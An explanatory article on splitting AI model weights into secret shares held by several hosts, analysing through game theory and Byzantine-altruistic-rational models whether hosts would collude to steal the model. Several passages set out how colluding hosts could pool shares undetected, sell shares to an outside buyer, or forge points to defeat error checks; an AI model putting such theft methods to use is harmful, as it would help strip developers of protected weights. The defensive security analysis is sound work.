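# Mixed Byzantine, altruistic and rational adversary models for hosts of secret-shared AI model weights

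## How model weights are split among hosts, and the three kinds of host

An AI developer can avoid keeping a complete copy of its model in any one place by splitting the model's weights into pieces, called shares, and giving one to each of several organisations, called hosts or custodians. A host learns nothing about the weights from a single share, but enough shares together reconstruct the whole model, so the protection lasts only as long as the hosts do not combine their shares. Whether they do depends on who they are and what they want, not on the cryptography. Some may be businesses that stay honest only while honesty is profitable, and others may serve a state or a cause regardless of profit. Mixed adversary models allow for both kinds at once, and also for hosts that follow the rules even when doing so loses them money.

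### What a thief gets

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, singled them out for protection because they embody everything expensive about training, which it said cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which he might infer from the weights, and computing power to run the model, which RAND said costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The developer's monitoring and usage limits run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to the stolen copy.

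Nobody can recall model weights once they leak. A court can order a thief to delete a file, but it cannot confirm that no other copy exists. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Punishing the thief does not make the weights secret again, though it may deter others.

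In ordinary commercial hosting, one outside company has everything it needs to get at a model's weights. *CloakLM* (2026) describes how weights are held in accelerator memory on hardware the model's owner does not control, where someone with access to the machines can reach them without breaking any trusted software. Splitting the weights is a way to use outside hosts without trusting any one of them with the full weights.

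### Secret sharing and thresholds

The simplest way to share a secret number is additive sharing, in which the shares look random but sum to the secret, as *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) explains. Rebuilding the secret takes every share, so losing one share loses the secret. The cryptographer Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme can tolerate lost shares because it uses a threshold, written m of n. Any m of the n shares are enough to rebuild the secret, and fewer than m reveal nothing.

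*High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes secret sharing using a polynomial f of degree d. The secret is f(0), and host i receives f(i). Any d + 1 hosts can recover f, and with it the secret, so the threshold m is d + 1.

In an example with three hosts and a threshold of two, the secret is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 11 (divide by 11 and keep the remainder). The developer picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. Host 1 receives f(1) = 10, host 2 receives f(2) = 13, which reduces to 2, and host 3 receives f(3) = 16, which reduces to 5. Hosts 2 and 3 can together see that the line rises by 3 per step, so they go back two steps from 2 and get −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Host 1 alone has only the number 10. For every possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one slope would have produced that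 10, and all slopes were equally likely, so host 1 learns nothing about the secret, however much computing power it has.

The running example has seven hosts and a threshold of five. The developer draws a new random polynomial of degree 4 for each weight and gives each host one point on it. Twenty-one different groups of five hosts could rebuild the model. Each share of a number is at least as large as the number itself, so each host needs at least as much storage as the whole model would take up. RAND expected frontier models to take up terabytes.

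### Running the model on shares

Hosts can run the model without reassembling the weights by using secure multi-party computation, in which several parties jointly compute a result while each keeps its own data hidden. The hosts also receive the user's prompt in shares. They work on shares throughout and return the answer in shares, which only the user combines.

Addition is easy. To add two shared values each host adds its own two shares, as *CryptPEFT* (2025) explains, and nobody sends a message. Multiplying a secret weight x by a secret intermediate value y takes more work. The usual method, which *SecureRouter* (2026) also uses, needs a Beaver triple: random numbers a, b and c, with c = ab, that someone has made and shared out beforehand. The hosts reveal only the differences ε = x − a and δ = y − b. Since a and b are random and serve once, the differences give away nothing about x or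 y. Each host can then work out its share of the product from

xy = c + εb + δa + εδ.

If x = 7, y = 3, a = 2 and b = 9, still modulo 11, then c is 7 and both differences are 5. The right-hand side is 7 + 45 + 10 + 25 = 87, which equals 10 modulo 11, as does 7 × 3 = 21.

A language model also applies functions that are not sums or products. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* and found that these functions account for most of the overhead, because the parties must exchange several rounds of messages to compute each one.

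The threshold also affects how many hosts are needed to multiply shares. In Zhang and colleagues' method, hosts multiply shares directly, without Beaver triples, and then bring the result back to the original degree. Multiplying two polynomials of degree d gives one of degree 2d, so this needs at least 2d + 1 hosts. For a threshold of five, d is 4 and the method needs nine hosts. Seven hosts would have to lower the threshold to four or use triples, which someone, perhaps the developer, would have to produce in bulk.

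### How close this is to practice

In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018), Martic, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind wanted to share control of a model so that every use required every party's consent. They judged multi-party computation too slow for training large networks and proposed a cruder method, in which Alice holds the first layer of the network, Bob holds the rest, and they pass intermediate results back and forth.

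Model splitting differs from secret sharing because Bob can read everything he holds and can try to retrain the layer he lacks. The team measured protection as the expected cost of that retraining divided by the cost of training the whole model, which gives a ratio between 0 and 1. In experiments on image classifiers and game-playing agents, the ratio depended more on which parameters were missing than on how many. The results are upper limits on protection, because a cleverer thief may know a faster way to retrain. Part of a split model has some value to a thief, unlike four of seven Shamir shares, which are worth nothing.

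Little work followed the 2018 scheme. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) noted that there was little research on model splitting and left demonstrations of shared governance by multi-party computation to future work. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) has since proposed a scheme, related to the 2018 one, in which a full set of weights never exists in one place.

The obstacle is still running time. Das and colleagues used the published timings of PUMA, a three-party secret-sharing system from 2023, to project timings for larger models. These figures are for hosts that share a fast local network.

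| Model size (parameters) | Time per token | Data exchanged per token |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion (published) | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB |
| 70 billion (projected) | about 27 minutes | about 21 GB |
| 405 billion (projected) | about 2.6 hours | about 119 GB |

Without cryptographic protection, a 70-billion-parameter model produces a token in tens of milliseconds. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) puts PUMA at about five minutes per token for the smallest of these sizes; the lower figure in the table excludes reading the prompt. The fastest family that Das and colleagues examined would need about two minutes per token at 70 billion parameters, but each query would use up some 1.4 terabytes of key material prepared in advance. The largest conventional (dense) model run under full cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, a record that had stood since 2024, while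 public models had passed a trillion.

Seven hosts would probably be slower than three. *Federated Inference* (2026) reports that going from two parties to five raised the running time of small networks from under a second to several seconds, not counting network delay. Zhang and colleagues tested larger groups, from 11 parties to 63, but on small image classifiers. With 11 parties on a simulated long-distance network, their protocol took 11 to 13 minutes, including preparation, to run one of these classifiers, VGG16. Independent hosts would seldom share a local network, so the long-distance figure is more relevant than a local one.

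Some faster results protect something other than the weights. *Maverick* (2026) runs Llama 4, a model of about 400 GB, at 7 to 33 tokens per second, but the user's faster machine computes part of the model, which suggests that the scheme hides prompts and not weights. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) treats the weights as public unless otherwise stated. Das and colleagues class 49 of their 62 systems as protecting the model as well as the input, but they mean that the weights are hidden from the client. In a protocol between a client and a provider, the provider still has the weights in readable form.

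No published research describes a frontier developer splitting its model weights among hosts. Zhou and colleagues assessed eight cryptographic inference protocols and found that nobody had evaluated any of them on a production service. Developers need not publish how they store their weights, however, so some may use such methods privately. A cheaper option could be for hosts to store shares without running the model, and for the developer to rebuild it in a guarded facility when needed. Storing shares is affordable today, but the facility would hold a complete copy that a thief could take.

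### Two duties, and only one that shows

A host owes the developer secrecy, meaning it gives its share to nobody, and availability, meaning it responds when the protocol requires it. In the running example, secrecy fails if five hosts combine their shares, and availability fails if three stop responding, because only four of the required five remain. A threshold of seven would make the model as hard as possible to steal, but it would also let any single host make the model unavailable.

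The developer notices a breach of availability within moments, because queries go unanswered. Pooling, the unauthorised combination of m or more shares, can happen without changing anything in the protocol's records. Five hosts can copy their share files to a computer outside the service and solve for the polynomials there, while their servers keep answering queries correctly. This is a deduction from how threshold sharing works, not an observed case. The hosts that did the copying hold the access logs that might show it, but evidence might turn up elsewhere, for example if an employee talks or a suspiciously familiar model comes on the market.

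Stronger protocols do not close this gap. Most private-inference research assumes semi-honest parties, which follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they see. Das and colleagues found that 55 of 62 systems make this assumption, and only four allow for parties that break the protocol. In *Silent Guardians*, Li and Zhang (2026) built a system of the stricter kind for decision trees, a simpler type of model, that lets the user detect a server tampering with a result. The guarantee covers only one malicious server out of two, and they leave collusion between servers to later work.

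### Rational, Byzantine and altruistic hosts

A rational host deviates from the rules only when this raises its known payoff. For example, a cloud company that earns a yearly fee for holding its share will pool that share with other hosts if its cut of the stolen model is worth more than the fees and penalties it expects to lose, given the chance of discovery. A coalition of such hosts has size k.

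A Byzantine host, or hostile host, may do anything, whether or not it profits. One example is a data-centre operator whose government has ordered it to hand over its share and will pay any fine. The term comes from distributed computing and also includes hosts that mean no harm, such as one whose servers an intruder controls or one whose faulty software sends nonsense. The number of Byzantine hosts is t.

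An altruistic host follows the rules even when it would gain by breaking them. The term describes a host's conduct, whatever its motive, so it covers both a university that turns down a bribe larger than its annual budget and a firm whose lawyers forbid taking bribes. The number of altruistic hosts is written a. Outsiders cannot see which kind a host is, since a hostile host can answer every query correctly for years. A host's kind can also change, as when a new owner makes an altruistic host rational.

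Designers of such systems mostly avoid asking which type each host is by assuming that fewer than m hosts will ever pool their shares. This is called a non-collusion assumption. Li and Zhang suggest running their two servers at independent cloud providers such as Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure, "making collusion unlikely in practice". In the seven-host example, the assumption is safe if three hosts are altruistic, because the other four cannot reach the threshold even if they all collude. It fails if five are hostile and willing to cooperate. In cases between these two, the outcome depends on the rational hosts.

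Computer scientists developed the models that combine the three types, including the formal BAR model (Byzantine, altruistic, rational), for other systems, such as services that many independent computers run together. No published work appears to apply these models to hosts of model weights, so conclusions about such hosts are extrapolated from general theory. The models fit imperfectly because a cheat in a cooperative service typically gains a little at a time, and the others can exclude it from the next round. Hosts of model weights need to pool their shares only once, and those that take part keep the model.

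## The case for relying on hosts' incentives

The incentive view is that hosts will not pool their shares because doing so would hurt their business. It is strongest when the developer picks hosts with a lot to lose. Unlike an anonymous computer on a public network, a large cloud company has signed a contract, owns data centres that a court can seize, and has other customers who would hesitate to use a supplier that had stolen from a client.

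Pooling shares is also a poor way to profit from theft. In the running example, with seven hosts and a threshold of five, a host needs at least four partners to steal the model, and every partner that receives the others' shares gets a complete copy. Cloud companies tend to compete with one another, so each would be giving the model to its rivals. If all five sold it, they would undercut one another until little profit remained, and they would also be competing with the developer.

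### The basic condition

A rational host refuses to pool when

G < p × L,

where G is what it gains from pooling, p is the chance that the developer finds out, and L is what the host then loses. L includes future fees from the developer, other customers' business, and any damages or fines. This is ordinary expected-value reasoning, applied here to hosts of weights.

Suppose a host would otherwise have spent $200 million training a comparable model, roughly what RAND reported for Gemini Ultra, and that discovery would cost it $1 billion. Pooling shares pays if the chance of discovery is below 20%. If that chance is only 5%, the loss from discovery would have to exceed $4 billion to deter the host.

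The need for partners raises p, because any partner may confess, fail an audit or employ someone who talks. If each of five hosts has an independent 5% chance of exposing the group, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, which is enough to deter the host in the example. With a threshold of two, a pair of hosts could reconstruct the weights, and the chance of exposure would be just under 10%. The developer could raise that chance by promising not to penalise the first host that confesses.

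This assumes that the developer knows the payoffs, or at least an upper limit for G and a lower limit for L. G is hard to bound because a model that saves a company $200 million in training costs may be worth far more than that if the company is about to lose a market. Employees' incentives can also differ from the company's. An administrator who can copy the share file has his own G and L, and may care little about his employer's reputation.

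Pooling must also be detectable. This is the weakest point in the argument, because hosts can pool their shares without leaving any trace in the protocol's records. Even if the stolen model turns up for sale, it does not identify the thieves. Any of 21 groups of five hosts could have produced it, and each host belongs to 15 of those groups, so without other evidence the developer can only put each host's probability of guilt at about 5/7. A contract could make all seven hosts pay whenever the model leaks. But a host that expected the others to pool would then pay whether or not it joined them, so the penalty would not deter it from joining.

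Finally, the developer must be able to collect the penalty. For a firm worth $100 million, a $1 billion penalty is no worse than a $100 million one. A company near bankruptcy has little left to lose, and a foreign one may be out of the court's reach. Lawsuits are also slow, and a host that cares mostly about this year's results will heavily discount a judgment ten years away.

### Reputation, penalties and law

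Papers that make the non-collusion assumption rarely put numbers on any of this. They usually give a few sentences of reasons.

Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Architecture for Cross-Institutional Collaborative RAG*, argue from reputation that institutions will not collude. Their system lets institutions such as hospitals and banks use a language model to answer questions from one another's documents without revealing the documents. They assume that institutions under privacy laws and commercial contracts will avoid misconduct that an auditor could later prove. Collusion would leave traces, such as unusual communications between the colluders, and would let each colluder report the other.

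The risk of betrayal is a good reason for caution, and it grows with the number of partners. The argument about traces is less convincing. Mao and colleagues hold that collusion "inevitably leaves severe digital footprints", but somebody has to look for these, and the colluders keep many of the logs. Hospital patients may also notice that their records have spread and complain, but nobody is in a similar position when a model is copied. The argument plausibly explains why p and L might be high for regulated institutions, and Mao and colleagues present it as an assumption, not a theorem.

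Li and Zhang concede that any two-server scheme of their kind has to assume the servers don't collude, because their shares together always reveal the secret. One of the two ways they suggest to make collusion less likely is for the model's owner to hire two cloud providers without telling either about the other, which works because their servers never exchange messages. This would suit hosts that only store shares, but it would be harder with hosts that run a language model on shares, since they usually have to exchange messages.

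Li and Zhang also suggest penalties. They cite a game-theoretic framework by Gong and colleagues that they say makes collusion economically irrational for the servers, but they treat it as an extra safeguard and do not work out the penalties for their own system. *Private Aggregate Queries to Untrusted Databases* (2024) also cites earlier work that models collusion as a game and designs retaliation so that colluding is not a stable strategy. Of all the arguments for non-collusion, this one comes closest to proof. But any such result assumes certain payoffs and a way of catching colluders, then derives how rational servers will behave. It cannot establish that real hosts have those payoffs.

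Ming, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *P2RAG*, rely on law and business interests to keep hosts from colluding. Their private document search runs on two servers, and they justify the usual assumption that the servers don't collude with a list that Microsoft researchers published in 2011. According to the list, collusion may be physically infeasible, too costly, illegal or against the parties' business interests. The list adds that attackers who break into the two systems separately may have no opportunity to coordinate, but this is reassuring only when the hosts are victims, not when they choose to steal.

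Ming and colleagues also give examples of products that depend on separation. The messaging service Signal uses secure hardware from different manufacturers for one of its features so that it doesn't have to trust any single manufacturer, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase divides trust between its own server and the user's device. These examples show that companies are willing to rely on separation, but they are not evidence that conflicting interests prevent collusion.

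These papers give evidence that their protocols are secure if hosts refuse to collude. None proves that hosts will refuse, and cryptography can't provide evidence that they will. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that proving a protocol secure when most parties are honest does not show that self-interested parties will stay honest. It cites a long line of work on blockchains in which the operators of the computers that maintain the ledger can profit by manipulating timestamps or their own rewards.

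### Why thieves might not trust one another

A theorem by Halpern and Teague gives the incentive view better support, although they wanted shares to be combined. *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (2004) asks whether parties who are supposed to reconstruct a secret together would do so out of self-interest. In its model, each party's payoff depends only on who learns the secret. Each party wants above all to learn it, and secondarily wants as few of the others as possible to learn it.

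Rival companies that each want a stolen model fit this description fairly well. Suppose exactly five of the seven hosts have agreed to pool their shares by sending them to one another at the same moment. Host 1 can send its share or withhold it.

| How many of the other four send | Host 1 sends | Host 1 withholds |
|---|---|---|
| All four | All five get the model | Only host 1 gets it |
| Three | Only the host that withheld gets it | Nobody gets it |
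| Two or fewer | Nobody gets it | Nobody gets it |

Withholding is never worse than sending for host 1, and it is better if three or four of the others send, so withholding weakly dominates sending. The other four hosts reason the same way, so all five keep their shares and nobody gets the model.

Adding rounds does not help if everyone knows which round is the last. No host sends its share in that round, because no later cooperation depends on it. Sending in the round before therefore gains a host nothing in the last round, so nobody sends then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Halpern and Teague proved that, for any threshold, if a protocol has a known end, repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies leaves only those in which nobody learns the secret. The proof is harder than this reasoning suggests, because deleting one strategy can remove the situation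 that made another look worse.

Five hosts can steal the model by pooling their shares, but each has a reason to wait for the other four to reveal theirs, since it could then reconstruct the model without revealing its own. Halpern and Teague saw this incentive as an obstacle, but it protects the developer.

A host can also cheat by sending a false share. In the earlier example with three hosts, a threshold of two and a secret of 7, host 2 holds 2 and host 3 holds 5. If host 2 sends a 4 instead, host 3 calculates that the secret is 2, while host 2 receives the genuine 5 and recovers the 7. Halpern and Teague rule this out by assuming that whoever issues the shares also authenticates them. A developer could leave the shares unsigned so that thieves can't use signatures to check each other's shares, though it might then find it harder to catch a host that tampers with the service.

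### Random test rounds

The argument from the last round fails if nobody knows which round is the last. In Halpern and Teague's simplest protocol, three parties need all three shares to recover the secret. In each round, every party secretly tosses a coin and sends its share only if the coin lands heads. They then reveal their coins. If someone tossed heads and sent nothing, the others stop for good. If nobody cheated but the secret is still unknown, the issuer deals new shares from a fresh polynomial, so that they cannot be combined with the old ones, and the parties try again.

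A party that tosses heads and withholds its share gets the secret alone only if both of the others also tossed heads, which has a probability of 1/4. Otherwise, withholding ends the game and the party gets nothing. It has to decide whether to withhold before it can know which of these will happen.

In this version, when exactly two coins land heads, the third party receives both of the other parties' shares and alone learns the secret, without having cheated. The full protocol fixes this flaw by having the parties calculate together whether the number of heads is odd, without revealing the individual coins. A party sends its share only if the number is odd and its own coin landed heads. With three heads, all three parties send their shares and learn the secret. With one head, only one party sends its share, and nobody learns the secret. With two heads or none, nobody sends a share.

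If α is the probability of heads, a party that is due to send its share and withholds it gets the secret alone with a probability of

α² / (α² + (1 − α)²).

With α = 1/3 this probability is 1/5. Suppose a party values learning the secret along with everyone else at 1, and nobody learning it at 0. Cheating then benefits the party only if it values having the secret alone at more than 5. With α = 1/10 the probability falls to 1/82, and the threshold rises to 82. A smaller α also makes the protocol slower, because it takes 5/α³ rounds on average, which is 135 rounds for α = 1/3 and 5,000 for α = 1/10.

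Larger groups can form three teams whose leaders collect their members' shares and run the exchange. But Halpern and Teague also proved that no protocol meets their standard when there are only two parties and both shares are needed, even with unlimited time. The two-server systems of Li and Zhang and of Ming and colleagues have this set-up, so mutual distrust is a better argument for those systems than for one with seven hosts.

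### How far distrust protects the weights

The randomised protocol would be awkward for thieves. After each failed round, it needs an honest issuer to deal new shares, and the developer will not do this for them. Halpern and Teague show that the parties can replace the issuer with multi-party computation, which hosts running a model on shares already use. Redealing terabytes of weights for hundreds or thousands of rounds would be very slow, but the hosts could first exchange encrypted copies of their share files and use the rounds only to release the short decryption keys. The use of encrypted copies is an extrapolation, not part of the 2004 paper. The protocol also depends on messages arriving on time. Halpern and Teague believe that rational secret sharing is impossible if there is no limit on how late a message can be.

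Fixed deadlines, on the other hand, may be less of an obstacle than the theorem suggests. Psomas and colleagues took the three-party protocol with α = 1/3 and stopped it after a fixed number of attempts, tied to the security parameter κ, which sets how hard the cryptography is to break. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/27, so the chance of reaching the deadline without success is about (26/27)^κ, or roughly 2% for κ = 100 and less than one in a trillion for κ = 1,000.

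In their version of the game, the value of the secret doubles whenever κ rises by one. A party's expected loss from the deadline is then (2^κ − 1)(26/27)^κ, which keeps growing even as the deadline becomes less likely to matter. They showed that the protocol with a deadline is therefore not a Nash equilibrium (a situation in which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone), or even close to one. They proposed a different standard, the pseudo-equilibrium, in which parties compare their average payoffs over a limited number of plays and ignore events too rare to show up in that many. The protocol with a deadline meets this standard.

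This result favours the thieves, since it implies that a deadline they will almost certainly never reach need not ruin their exchange. The pseudo-equilibrium solves a difficulty that comes from exponentially growing payoffs, whereas the value of a stolen model is limited. If that value is fixed, the expected gain from exploiting the deadline shrinks towards zero as the number of attempts rises. Hosts that ignore tiny gains would then go through with the exchange, even though they can steal the model only once and cannot average over many plays.

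Thieves could also avoid the problem more simply by recruiting a sixth host. If the other five send their shares, all six get the model whether or not the sixth sends, so withholding no longer wins it sole possession, and sending is a Nash equilibrium. Halpern and Teague acknowledge this for any group larger than the threshold. They reject the equilibrium only because withholding is still never worse and would be better if another host failed to send, which is a much weaker reason to break an agreement. They also note that their impossibility result does not hold under another common standard, trembling-hand equilibrium, which requires a strategy to remain sensible when the other parties occasionally make mistakes.

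The hosts could instead give their shares to a go-between they all trust, who would release the model to everyone or to no one. Or an outsider could buy the shares for cash. Hosts that sell never receive the model, so they no longer care who else does, and they do not have the two preferences that the theorem assumes. The price the buyer would have to pay depends on who the other hosts are. Distrust makes it harder for rivals to organise a theft among themselves, but it does little to stop an organiser who can pay for the shares, so the developer has to rely on the penalties to deter one.

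### Hosts whose payoffs are unknown

To set those penalties, the developer needs to know what the hosts want. Thieves likewise need some knowledge of one another's payoffs to choose α, although Halpern and Teague point out that a rough idea is enough. A rough idea is often available for a listed company, because its accounts show what it owns and how much it earns from customers who might leave, and its competitors are publicly known.

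For some hosts, a developer cannot estimate G and L even roughly. A data-centre operator acting on government orders has an L close to zero if the government pays its fines, and its G depends on what the government would do to it for refusing. An activist who thinks that everyone should have the model prefers more recipients to fewer, and so would send its share in the first round or the last, whether or not it got anything in return. Both are Byzantine hosts, and the developer cannot use the condition G < p × L to set a penalty for them.

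## The case for modelling Byzantine, altruistic and rational hosts together

A developer may be able to estimate the payoffs of six of its hosts but have no idea what the seventh wants. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) proposed a model for such mixed groups in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*. They had in mind services that many people run together with nobody in charge, such as file backup among students in a dormitory, and wanted to prove that such a service works even if most of its members are selfish and a few are broken or malicious.

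### Why neither theory is enough alone

Byzantine fault tolerance already gave engineers a way to deal with malicious members of a service. The designer assumes that some of the computers, or nodes, may do anything, and proves that the service still works for the others. The proof needs a limit on the number of faulty nodes, usually less than a third of the total. But every deviation counts as a fault, including a selfish one. If nodes benefit from cheating, all of them may cheat, and no such limit is believable. *Leveraging Altruism in Cooperative Services* (Martin, 2007) gives the example of Gnutella, a file-sharing network where 66% of users shared no files.

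Game theory models selfish behaviour, but it usually assumes that everyone pursues a known payoff. A single node that does not can invalidate the result. Martin gives the example of a misconfigured router that announced itself in 1997 as the best path to most of the internet, disrupting connections around the world for over two hours. An analysis of network operators' incentives would not have predicted this.

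Hosts of model weights present both problems. Planning for only one or two hostile hosts is not enough if a high enough price would tempt five companies, and the condition G < p × L does not deter an activist.

### Three classes and two standards

In the BAR model, a rational node has a utility function that the designer knows. The function includes the benefits of taking part and costs such as storage, bandwidth and possible fines. The Byzantine class includes nodes that pursue a goal the designer does not know, such as harming the service. A host can therefore choose its actions carefully to serve its goal and still be Byzantine. Whether states belong in this class depends on how much a developer can learn about their goals.

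"Altruistic" here means only that a host follows the protocol, so an activist host that publishes the weights for the good of humanity is Byzantine. The Texas group later renamed altruistic nodes "acquiescent" to avoid this confusion.

Aiyer and colleagues defined two standards for a protocol. An incentive-compatible Byzantine fault-tolerant (IC-BFT) protocol meets its specification, and it is in every rational node's interest to follow it exactly. A Byzantine, altruistic and rational tolerant (BART) protocol meets its specification even if rational nodes deviate from it when doing so benefits them. Every IC-BFT protocol is also BART, but a BART protocol need not be IC-BFT.

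Suppose a developer asks its hosts to return their shares on request and to keep three backup copies. If hosts find it cheaper to keep two copies, the arrangement is not IC-BFT. It can still be BART if two copies are enough for the developer to recover the shares.

### What the model assumes

At most (n − 2)/3 of the n nodes may be Byzantine, so the model allows one Byzantine host out of seven, and a developer that wants to allow for two needs eight hosts. Ordinary Byzantine fault tolerance can handle two out of seven. The extra node is needed to deal with selfishness. In the group's protocol, nodes take turns proposing the next entry in a shared log, and a slow proposer has a selfish interest in holding up the round until the others accept its entry. The protocol therefore excludes the proposer from the steps that finish the round, so it needs one more node to complete them.

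The model also assumes that a trusted authority decides who may join and that every member has a verified identity. These assumptions fit weight hosts better than they fit most online services, because a developer chooses its hosts and signs contracts with them.

Rational nodes must gain from the service in the long run, and they follow the protocol if they are indifferent between following it and deviating. Each one also assumes that the maximum number of Byzantine nodes is present and that these will act in whatever way hurts it most.

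The proofs rely heavily on this pessimism. In a system of seven nodes, one of them Byzantine, a proposer needs answers from five of the other six to get its entry into the log. It could save a little bandwidth by not sending a message to one of them, but that node would then ignore it. If the Byzantine node ignored it too, only four would answer, and the proposer would lose its place in the service. Because it assumes the worst, it sends the message.

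Aiyer and colleagues assume that rational nodes do not collude. They count any nodes that do as Byzantine, and leave relaxing this assumption to future work.

### Proofs of misbehaviour

Rational nodes behave well in this model because the others can catch them and throw them out. The best evidence is what Aiyer and colleagues call a proof of misbehaviour, a set of signed messages that is enough on its own to show that the sender misbehaved. For example, a node signs a promise to store a file with a particular hash (a short fingerprint of the contents). When it is later asked for the file, it signs a reply with the wrong contents. Anyone can compare the two messages and see that the node broke its promise.

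Silence is harder to punish because, if Alice complains that Bob never answered her, the others cannot tell whether Bob ignored the request or Alice never sent it. In the group's solution, the nodes keep a shared log that can be trusted as long as no more than the permitted number of them are Byzantine. Alice sends her request through the log, so everyone sees it, and if Bob does not reply in time, enough of the nodes sign a statement that he did not.

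Sending every file through the log would be slow, so Alice first records only a short summary of her request and then deals with Bob directly. If he ignores her, she sends the whole request through the log, where answering takes more of his resources. He knows this, so he answers the first time. For a 2 MB file, the shortcut reduced storage time by 40% and cut network traffic to a fifth.

Other choices can't be checked, so the designers made sure that a node saves nothing by being dishonest about them. For instance, a node that reports it never received an entry must send a message as long as the longest possible entry.

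The group built a backup service, BAR-B, on these principles. The owner of a file encrypts it, divides it into chunks with some redundancy and sends them to other nodes, which sign receipts. Nodes must also regularly audit one another's records to check that no node is using more than its fair share of space. The service evicts any node convicted by a proof of misbehaviour.

On 11 ordinary desktop machines of the time, storing 100 MB took 219 seconds and retrieving it took 90 seconds. After a disk failure, a node recovered its data in just under six minutes. The shared log handled about 15 requests per second. Agreeing on one entry took under 60 milliseconds with five nodes and 175 with 23, whereas an established protocol that did not account for selfishness took 15 milliseconds on weaker hardware. These speeds are acceptable for backup. The researchers ran all the machines themselves, mostly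 without introducing failures, so the tests measured only the safeguards' effect on speed. The evidence that selfish users would comply is a mathematical proof that depends on assumptions about what those users want.

### Storing and serving shares

Aiyer and colleagues did not consider secret shares, but their method for files works for them with few changes. The developer sends each host its share, gets a signed receipt that includes the share's hash, and occasionally asks for the share back. If a host returns the wrong data, its receipt and its reply together prove the fault, and the developer can take both messages to court.

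The developer could also serve as the witness, since this service has somebody in charge. But a host facing a large penalty for failing to answer might not trust the developer's account, and a log kept by all the hosts would be better evidence. In the running example, the developer needs five hosts. If the one Byzantine host stops answering, six remain, so another can be down for repairs.

Hosts that run the model on their shares are harder to police, because nobody can check a host's arithmetic directly without seeing its share. Standard error correction can detect false values without revealing the shares. Whenever the hosts reveal a masked value during a multiplication, their seven points should all lie on one polynomial of degree 4. If one host sends a false point, the other six still fit a polynomial of that degree, so the false point can be identified.

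Two lying hosts would defeat the check. They can take a polynomial that is zero at four of the other five hosts' positions and add its values at their own positions to their points. Six of the seven points then fit a false polynomial, and the remaining honest host looks like the liar. This duty therefore also depends on the limit of one Byzantine host in seven.

### Why the model says little about secrecy

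Secrecy was hardly an issue in the backup service because the owner encrypted every chunk and kept the key, so nodes that swapped chunks would have had only unreadable data. A developer that did the same with model weights would still have to protect the key, because anyone who stole it and enough of the stored data would have the model. The encryption would also stop hosts from using their shares to run the model.

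A host that leaks its share produces no proof of misbehaviour. It still has the share, so it can return the right data, answer on time and pass every audit. If someone else were found with the share, the host would be a suspect, but it could blame an intruder.

Martin explains that punishment does not deter deviations that nobody can detect, so the protocol must ensure that a node gains nothing from them. If a node would lie to save a few bytes, the designer can make the honest message just as short, but no change to the message format would make a share of a $200 million model worthless to a thief.

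Another difficulty is that the BAR model bans collusion, so five companies that pool their shares for profit count as five Byzantine hosts. The model allows only one among seven hosts, so its guarantees no longer apply. If the developer insists that at most one host is Byzantine, secrecy follows immediately, because that host has one share and no rational host will give it another. But the developer has then assumed the absence of collusion that it wanted to establish, so for secrecy the BAR model includes the non-collusion assumption rather than replacing it.

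A host that sells its share to an outside buyer is making its own decision, so the developer could treat it as rational. But nothing in the protocol would make the host worse off for selling, so it would be deterred only if G < p × L.

The assumption that rational nodes expect the worst may not hold for a company that expects to make hundreds of millions from a stolen model. Such a company may accept some risk, as companies do in most of their business. If the assumption did hold, a host invited to pool its shares would refuse, because it would assume that one of its partners was hostile and would report it. That caution is plausible in a student who could save a little bandwidth at the risk of losing all her files.

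### Protocols that make use of altruists

Aiyer and colleagues included altruistic nodes in their model but did not rely on them. Their proofs assume that every non-Byzantine node is rational. In *How to Leverage Altruism*, Martin and Alvisi (2007) objected that this wastes goodwill, because such protocols make altruistic nodes behave like selfish ones.

Martin and Alvisi proposed that a protocol should include steps that only altruistic nodes will carry out. The designer also specifies a range of behaviour for rational nodes, which they call the rational envelope, and must prove that no rational node gains by leaving it. The service must work whatever the rational nodes do within that range.

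In Martin's example, nodes broadcast messages so that everyone receives the same one. Each node declares whether it is busy or idle, and idle nodes get more of the work. Nobody can check these declarations, so rational nodes always claim to be busy, while altruistic ones tell the truth and relieve nodes that really are busy. Without altruistic nodes, the work is spread evenly and the broadcast still succeeds. The designer never needs to know which nodes are altruistic.

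*It's on Me! The Benefit of Altruism in BAR Environments* (Wong and Alvisi, 2010) identifies a case in which altruists are necessary. Two participants are dealing with each other for the last time. One holds something the other wants, and sending it takes a little effort. The requester can pester the holder for it, which takes a little effort from both. A selfish holder sends only to stop the pestering, and a selfish requester pesters only if it might work. If each knows that the other is either selfish or Byzantine, neither has any reason to act first, so the exchange doesn't happen.

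A few altruists change this. The requester pesters the holder because the holder might be an altruist who will respond, and a selfish holder then sends what was requested to stop the pestering. In simulations, selfish participants cooperated even when fewer than 10% of the population were altruistic, over half of the rest were Byzantine and the network lost 5% of messages. But when altruists responded to every request, cooperation required an implausibly high share of altruists, and sometimes it failed altogether.

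A host's last exchange with the developer comes when the contract ends and the developer asks it to delete its share. A rational host gains nothing by complying, might find a buyer for the share later, and has no more fees to lose. Repeating the request doesn't help, because the host can falsely claim to have deleted the share. Unless the contract includes penalties that apply after it ends and a way to detect breaches, the developer has to rely on altruistic hosts, which delete their shares because they agreed to.

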